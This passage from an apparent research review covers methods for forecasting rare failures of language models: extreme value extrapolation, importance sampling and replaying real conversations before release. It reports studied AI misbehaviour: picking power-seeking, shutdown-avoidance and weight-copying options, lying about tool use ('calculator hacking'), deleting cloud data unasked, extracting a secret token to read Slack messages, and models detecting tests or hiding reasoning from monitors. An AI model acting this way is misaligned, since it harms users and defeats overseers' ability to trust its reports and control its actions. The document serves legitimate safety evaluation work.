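A test set of 1,000 queries is large enough to estimate *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000) but not *Q*(100,000). To estimate *Q*(100,000), Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from.

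The team assumes one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, and applies it to a transformed elicitation probability called the elicitation score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

Every value of *ψ*, however large, corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

For a Gumbel distribution with location *μ* and spread *β*, the chance that a score exceeds *ψ* is

*S*(*ψ*) = 1 − exp(−e<sup>−(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*</sup>).

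Far out in the tail, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e<sup>−*ε*</sup> is close to *ε* when *ε* is small, log *S*(*ψ*) is close to −(*ψ* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives a score of *μ* + *β* log *n*, and undoing the transformation gives

−log *Q*(*n*) = e<sup>−*μ*</sup> *n*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor.

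The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000, the second highest the top 2/1,000, and the tenth highest the top 10/1,000. An ordinary least-squares fit between these scores and the logarithms of the fractions gives the slope and intercept.

An invented example shows the extrapolation. Suppose the 1-in-100 query fails with probability 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 query with probability 0.0001. On a base-10 scale, −log *p* has dropped from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third, and the forecast repeats that reduction at every step:

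| Number of queries | −log<sub>10</sub> *p* of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 0.065 |

Extending the hundredfold rise in *p* itself would instead give 0.01 at 10,000 queries, 1 at 100,000, and an impossible 100 at a million.

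The same line predicts that the worst query will pass 0.5 at about 2.4 billion queries, but this prediction is fragile. If the second measurement had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 0.017 to 0.003, and the worst query would not pass 0.5 until about 4 trillion queries. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries happen to be in the test set.

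The team justifies the Gumbel shape by analogy with training. As developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Picking the worst of *n* queries is also a kind of optimisation, so a similar relationship seems plausible. It isn't guaranteed, and the team suggests testing which of the three shapes fits best in later work.

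### How the forecasts compared with larger tests

The main experiments checked whether models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

Sampling thousands of answers to each query would have taken too much computation. So for most experiments, the team chose one short harmful answer per substance and computed the exact probability that the model would give it, which takes a single pass through the network. This underestimates the probability of a harmful answer, because the model can convey the same information in many other words.

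The researchers split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and so lets typical queries dominate. An error of 1 in this table means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal method |
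|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to, because the method gives no margin of error.

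The tail method was less likely to give developers false confidence, because it underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The log-normal method's error in behaviour frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, presumably because typical queries provide little information about extreme ones.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, although the probabilities were much larger than before. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5.

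The misaligned choices in the table came from ordinary use, without an attacker. Companies often give a model a system prompt that assigns it a role, such as sales or medical assistant, and some roles may make it more likely to seek power. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

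The worst-query forecasts were very accurate overall, but their average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the model above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful. The log-normal method's average error in those cases was 0.28. The two methods did about equally well when the team averaged over sets of ten questions. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

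Forecasts can also guide attackers hired to test a model. In 223 simulated cases, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the more dangerous query for the same money. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

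These forecasts extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking them required running the larger test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. But going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as anyone has checked. In the work on attackers, the forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and the gap grew as they extrapolated further.

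### Importance sampling

The forecast depends on accurate elicitation probabilities. With plain sampling, measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million answers to the same query. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling.

Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let *F*(*y*) be 1 if the judge counts *y* as a failure and 0 otherwise. With *N* answers drawn from the proposal, the estimated failure probability is

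*P̂* = (1/*N*) × the sum over all *N* answers of *F*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*q*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

On average this is correct. The proposal produces *y* with probability *q*(*y*), which cancels the *q*(*y*) in the weight and leaves the original probability.

The average can hide a serious problem, though. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.0001:

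| | Original model | Balanced proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| Weight of each A | – | 0.0002 | 0.00012 |
| Weight of each B | – | 0.0002 | 40 |

About 50 of 100 answers from the balanced proposal are failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which is typically accurate to within 10%.

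The lopsided proposal fails just as often, but almost always in way A. In nearly every run, its estimate is therefore about 0.00006, which is 40% too low. Only one run in 10,000 would include a B, which would raise the estimate to about 0.4, or 4,000 times the true value. These rare overestimates make the average over all runs exactly right. If the proposal could never produce B, the average would also be too low.

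Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two influences on accuracy. In a slightly rearranged form, their formula for the squared relative error is

(1 − *r* + *D*)/(*rN*).

Here *r* is the chance that an answer from the proposal is a failure, and *D* measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different failures. Both proposals have *r* = 0.5, but *D* is 0 for the balanced one and about 80,000 for the lopsided one. Although half of the lopsided proposal's answers are failures, it needs 16 times as many answers as plain sampling from the original model to reach the same accuracy.

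A standard warning sign is that a few large weights dominate the estimate. In a typical lopsided run, every failure has the same weight, so this check does not detect a problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights cannot show whether a proposal covers unobserved failures.

Good coverage is especially hard to achieve for language, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each token of a 100-token answer only 1.1 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the weight is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 14,000.

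### Four estimators from 2026

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most likely next token, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

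The team then estimated each request's elicitation probability by importance sampling, drawing answers from the same model with its activations altered to make harmful answers more common. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

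Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests that produced no failures in those samples. This is a fair test for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but it does not check their far lower estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

They also used the estimates to forecast the worst-query risk on new queries, which addresses the weakness of relying on one fixed harmful answer. The team randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to predict the rest. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set used to predict it and contained rewordings of the same requests.

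Much rarer events need a reference value that researchers can calculate without waiting for the events to happen. Yang and colleagues used simple events, such as whether a given token appears in the next 50. At every step the model assigns that token some probability, even when it picks another. The team added up these probabilities in each run until the token first appeared, then averaged the totals over many runs to estimate its true chance of appearing. Every run contributes to the estimate, so they could measure probabilities as low as one in a billion with an error of about 1%.

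The proposed method uses a copy of the model with retrained weights. Training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for departing from the original, with the penalty adjusted as training proceeds. The method was tested on GPT-2 Small, an older model with about 120 million parameters, using tokens with a chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token continuation. It needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. With training included, it was still more than 800 times as efficient.

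The advantage shrank when the event had several parts. The largest advantage was 35-fold for three words in a fixed order and 11-fold for three words in any order, since the proposal then had to cover every ordering. For the most common ordered sequence, which occurs about once in 400 continuations, training the proposal made the method take about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. Harmful behaviour resembles these compound events more than it resembles a single token, because a model can express it in many ways.

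*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model without a proposal. The method pauses the model while it is writing many answers at once and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

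Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, look dangerous. The method replaces those 2 with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If 5 of the copies end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimate. Grouping the answers poorly wastes samples but does not bias the estimate.

The savings were modest. On a test of toxic stories with a small model, the best version in the main comparison was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that grouped answers only by their toxicity so far was less than half as efficient. The reference probability of 0.0000124 had a margin of error of about 28%, because it was based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples.

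Samples drawn from the original model also stay useful when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff after sampling, which made failures almost seven times as common. Two proposal-based methods, reusing their old samples, underestimated the new probability by about 60% because their proposals had concentrated on the old failures. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that grouped answers using the model's internal activations were off by about 1% to 2%.

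*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) re-examines Wu and Hilton's test of methods for estimating how often random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. Importance sampling did best in that test, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so without the adjustment it estimated their probability as zero.

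Parulekar and Liu instead break one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes the first cutoff, and one in ten of those passes the next, nine such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. After each step, the method discards the activations that fell short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. This avoids most estimates of zero, but the varied copies may be activations that no real input would produce.

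The new method beat or roughly matched the older ones when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations did best because it tends to overestimate. The rarest reference values were noisy here too. Even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, which leaves a margin of error of about 48%.

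| Study | Probability estimated | Models | Saving over plain sampling | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, April | Harmful answer to a fixed query | Five open chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | 10 to 20 times | 10,000 plain samples per query |
| Parulekar and Liu, July | Chosen token as top prediction on random input | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | Not given as a multiple | 4.3 billion plain samples per input type |
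| Yang and colleagues, September | Chosen tokens or profanity after a fixed prompt | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | Over 800 times for very rare single tokens, at most 35 for three-word events | Calculated from next-token probabilities, or plain sampling for profanity |
| Liu and colleagues, October | Toxic story or harmful answer to a fixed prompt | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | About 2 times at best in the main story test | 10,000 to about a million plain samples |

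The methods can't be ranked by how many samples they save, because plain sampling needs ten times as many samples whenever an event becomes ten times rarer. A method tested on one-in-a-hundred-million events can therefore save far more than one tested on 1-in-10,000 events. The largest savings are for events that a computer can define exactly. For harmful answers, the evidence only covers rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and the largest model tested is far smaller than those that leading companies sell.

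### What has to hold in real use

A forecast can be wrong even if every measured elicitation probability is exact, because the tail may change shape beyond the tested range. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test set of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not include the phrase, so it would not affect the fitted line. In the invented example, the line puts one query in 2.4 billion above a threshold of 0.5, but the true rate would be 240 times as high.

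Small changes in how people word their requests can matter as much as the number of queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 0.19. A million queries with an average elicitation probability of one in a million would be expected to produce one failure. If a thousand of those queries instead used a wording with a probability of 0.19, the expected number of failures would rise by about 190.

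Attackers make such switches on purpose. Jones and colleagues assumed that people draw queries at random from a fixed source and never learn from the answers. A real attacker who found the forecast's 1-in-100,000 query, which has an elicitation probability of 0.017, could repeat it and get a harmful answer after about 60 attempts on average. The attacker could also publish the query. Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecast during deployment. This would help with gradual changes in use, but the forecast would account for a new attack only after people had started using it.

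The judge also needs to be more accurate when failures are rare. If a model fails once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. Reviewers can correct this by reading the flagged answers, but that won't reveal harmful answers that the judge accepted. The keyword test in Jones and colleagues' experiment could make both kinds of error, since a refusal may mention the keyword and a useful answer may omit it.

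### A failure rate is not a location

Even a perfect forecast of how often queries cross the boundary of the safe operating region would not show where that boundary lies. Two models could each fail on one query in a million and still have safe regions with almost nothing in common. One might always fail on a single obscure topic, which a filter could block. The other might fail unpredictably on every topic, in which case no filter on its inputs would help.

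Extreme-value forecasting reduces each query to one number, which discards what the query was about. The line through the ten highest numbers is therefore the same whether the queries behind them concern one subject or ten. The method can predict that one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 0.017, but not what that query will be.

Importance sampling helps somewhat more, because it produces actual failures that a developer can read. Yang and colleagues suggest using these failures to learn how a model reaches them. But the failures all follow a prompt that somebody has already chosen, and they include only the kinds that the proposal distribution covers.

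## Replaying real conversations before release

A developer whose last model has millions of users can take conversations that people had with that model and see how the next one would have replied, so it does not have to invent test prompts. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

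### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, *Y*. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, *X*, writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
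4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the AI graders that detect each kind, and counts how often the graders flag a reply.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with *X*, and the team compares the two counts.

Write *r*<sub>*c*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) for the share of *X*'s replies to *Y*'s prefixes that show misbehaviour *c*, and *r*<sub>*c*</sub>(*X*) for the share in real use after release. The forecast is simply that

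*r*<sub>*c*</sub>(*X*) ≈ *r*<sub>*c*</sub>(*X* → *Y*).

Replaying real conversations estimates how often ordinary use takes the candidate model outside its safe operating region. It also gives developers the failing conversations to read.

Freezing the graders makes the comparison fair, but the forecast then predicts only the rate of replies the graders will flag. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the flagged rate exactly while the true rate of harmful replies is twice as high.

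The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software removed information that could identify users. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders, copies of GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The others mostly concerned dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

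The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before it first looked at the real outcomes.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

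Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the test could not detect any change. For smaller real changes, the simulation was right 8 times out of 14 and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin flip. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

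Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as Williams and colleagues report them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
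| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve and that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but both became more common.

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any forecast will correlate well if it reflects that some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

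The team had preregistered the claim that its forecasts would beat this assumption of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast *p* by

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *K* is the number of cases among *N* real replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To see whether chance could explain the average, the team reversed the sign of the difference between the two methods in every possible combination of categories. About two thirds of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (*p* = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim.

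The simulation would have had the better average score if one category, fabricated facts, had been excluded. The registered analysis also contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for that category at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. With the error, *p* was 0.20.

A second preregistered claim, that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than the difficult prompts, fared better. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt, so those prompts gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. The team corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and says the overall result is therefore no longer confirmatory.

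Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation does best where it matters most. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed. A developer also has to decide whether to trust a forecast before knowing which group a category will fall into.

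OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a small median error, a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might appear in the forecast as 15 or 6.67. The largest errors were more than ten times that size. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it harder to tell whether an alarming forecast is accurate.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

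Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. Their automated auditor found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so the method would have revealed the problem in advance. The old conversations did not have to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own responses. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, since it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

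Calculator hacking was also the method's worst failure. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 17,000 cases per billion replies, but the actual rate was 352,000, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

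*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

In the first bracket, only the prefixes differ. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so any gap comes from the simulated environment. If the change in prefixes doubles a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

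The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Tools are one likely cause, because a web search or file read may return something different in a replay. But the team suspects the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this.

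This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software but cannot control what people will ask. But requests still change. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. The team sampled from a long period and now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better.

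### Do models notice the replay?

Real conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a test. To check this, the team had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations and compared the results with real use and with six groups of traditional tests. They used three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. For the other two, AI monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One monitor looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how somebody would grade or monitor it.

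| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

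Replays aroused slightly less suspicion of being in a test than real use did. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger suspicion, and these are more common in real use than in replays without simulated tools. If so, the lower level of suspicion is partly another sign that the replay environment is imperfect.

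### Simulating an agent's tools

Chats are easier to replay than coding tasks, in which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read and change files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The files have also usually changed since the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator could consult:

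- the original task, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only versions of network services.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real and simulated continuations of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

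The result depends on the judge, and a more capable one might notice more. The team had also tuned the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for that release, gave a success rate of 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as both candidate and judge. Some of the difference may arise because a new model writes differently from the one that produced the original, rather than because of the tools.

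### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI had already used replays for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By July the simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking.

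OpenAI could not complete the fifth step, checking old forecasts, as planned. It had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. It says it will make such checks a priority. Without them, a developer has less evidence that the simulation predicts the future as well as it reproduces the past.

OpenAI was able to roughly check one forecast about coding agents. Replays of internal tasks indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The test was easier than a true forecast, though, because some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

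OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no such cases is compatible with a rate of up to one in 18,000 on similar tasks.

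These replays were also less convincing to the models than the earlier chat replays. Astra's chain of thought showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the comparison would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore excluded every task in which either model showed suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check would miss any suspicion the models didn't write down.

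The same limitation affects the flags. The graders read the chain of thought to judge whether a model is deceiving somebody, and Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. A drop in deception flags could therefore mean that the model deceived people less often, or that the graders saw less evidence when it did. The problem is smaller for highly destructive actions, because a monitor can recognise most of them from the action alone.

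### The same method with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

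For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from about 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would do better. WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations are roughly 1.5 to 2.5 years older than the model.

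In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outside researchers also lack access to the chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which included two more models, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to spot without seeing the model's reasoning.

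Unlike private prompts, public ones let anyone compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 public prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and both methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Everyday chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although using a different OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking.

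### What falls below the detection floor

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and about 37% of such samples would not contain it at all. In a billion messages, it would occur about 5,000 times.

The team's third preregistered claim was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in 1 in 35,000 or more of GPT-5.4's replies. At that rate, the 700,000 real conversations would contain about 20 cases. Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example, and the team assumed that its audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The audit found nothing new. Even if that assumption is right, a new kind of misbehaviour could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

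A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion. A developer who wanted to see ten examples would need about 100 million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does. This would help developers find rarer failures with the same number of replays, but only failures that some old conversation can trigger.

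### Conversations that have not happened yet

Every prefix comes from a conversation that people had with an earlier model. If a new model can make payments and its predecessor could not, the old conversations won't include requests to make a payment. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide no evidence about such jumps in what a model can do. A new product or a world event can also change what people ask for.

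Users also adapt to what a model says, but a replay stops after one reply from the candidate, so it includes no user reactions. In the team's early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about average rates in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence about attackers. The old conversations contain jailbreaks that people wrote for the old model, but not the ones that attackers will develop against the new one.

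Long agent tasks raise a related problem because the candidate takes over partway through, with another model's plan and mistakes. Suppose the candidate tends to take a careless shortcut early in a task and hide the damage an hour later. A replay that starts in the middle would begin from the old model's careful work, so the candidate would have no damage to hide and the replay would not reveal this behaviour.

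The main study also left out business accounts, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. It excluded Temporary Chats and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide have a reason to use Temporary Chats or withhold that permission, so the sample may underrepresent deliberate misuse.

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial tests, red-teaming and targeted analysis of tail risks. It says all three are still needed for failures too rare to appear in a sample of past conversations.

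## Tests that the model recognises

Replayed conversations look like ordinary use, but ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to attack a computer network. Testers who want to know when a model would attack one have to build artificial scenarios. Models increasingly recognise these scenarios as tests, and they sometimes mistake real situations for tests too.
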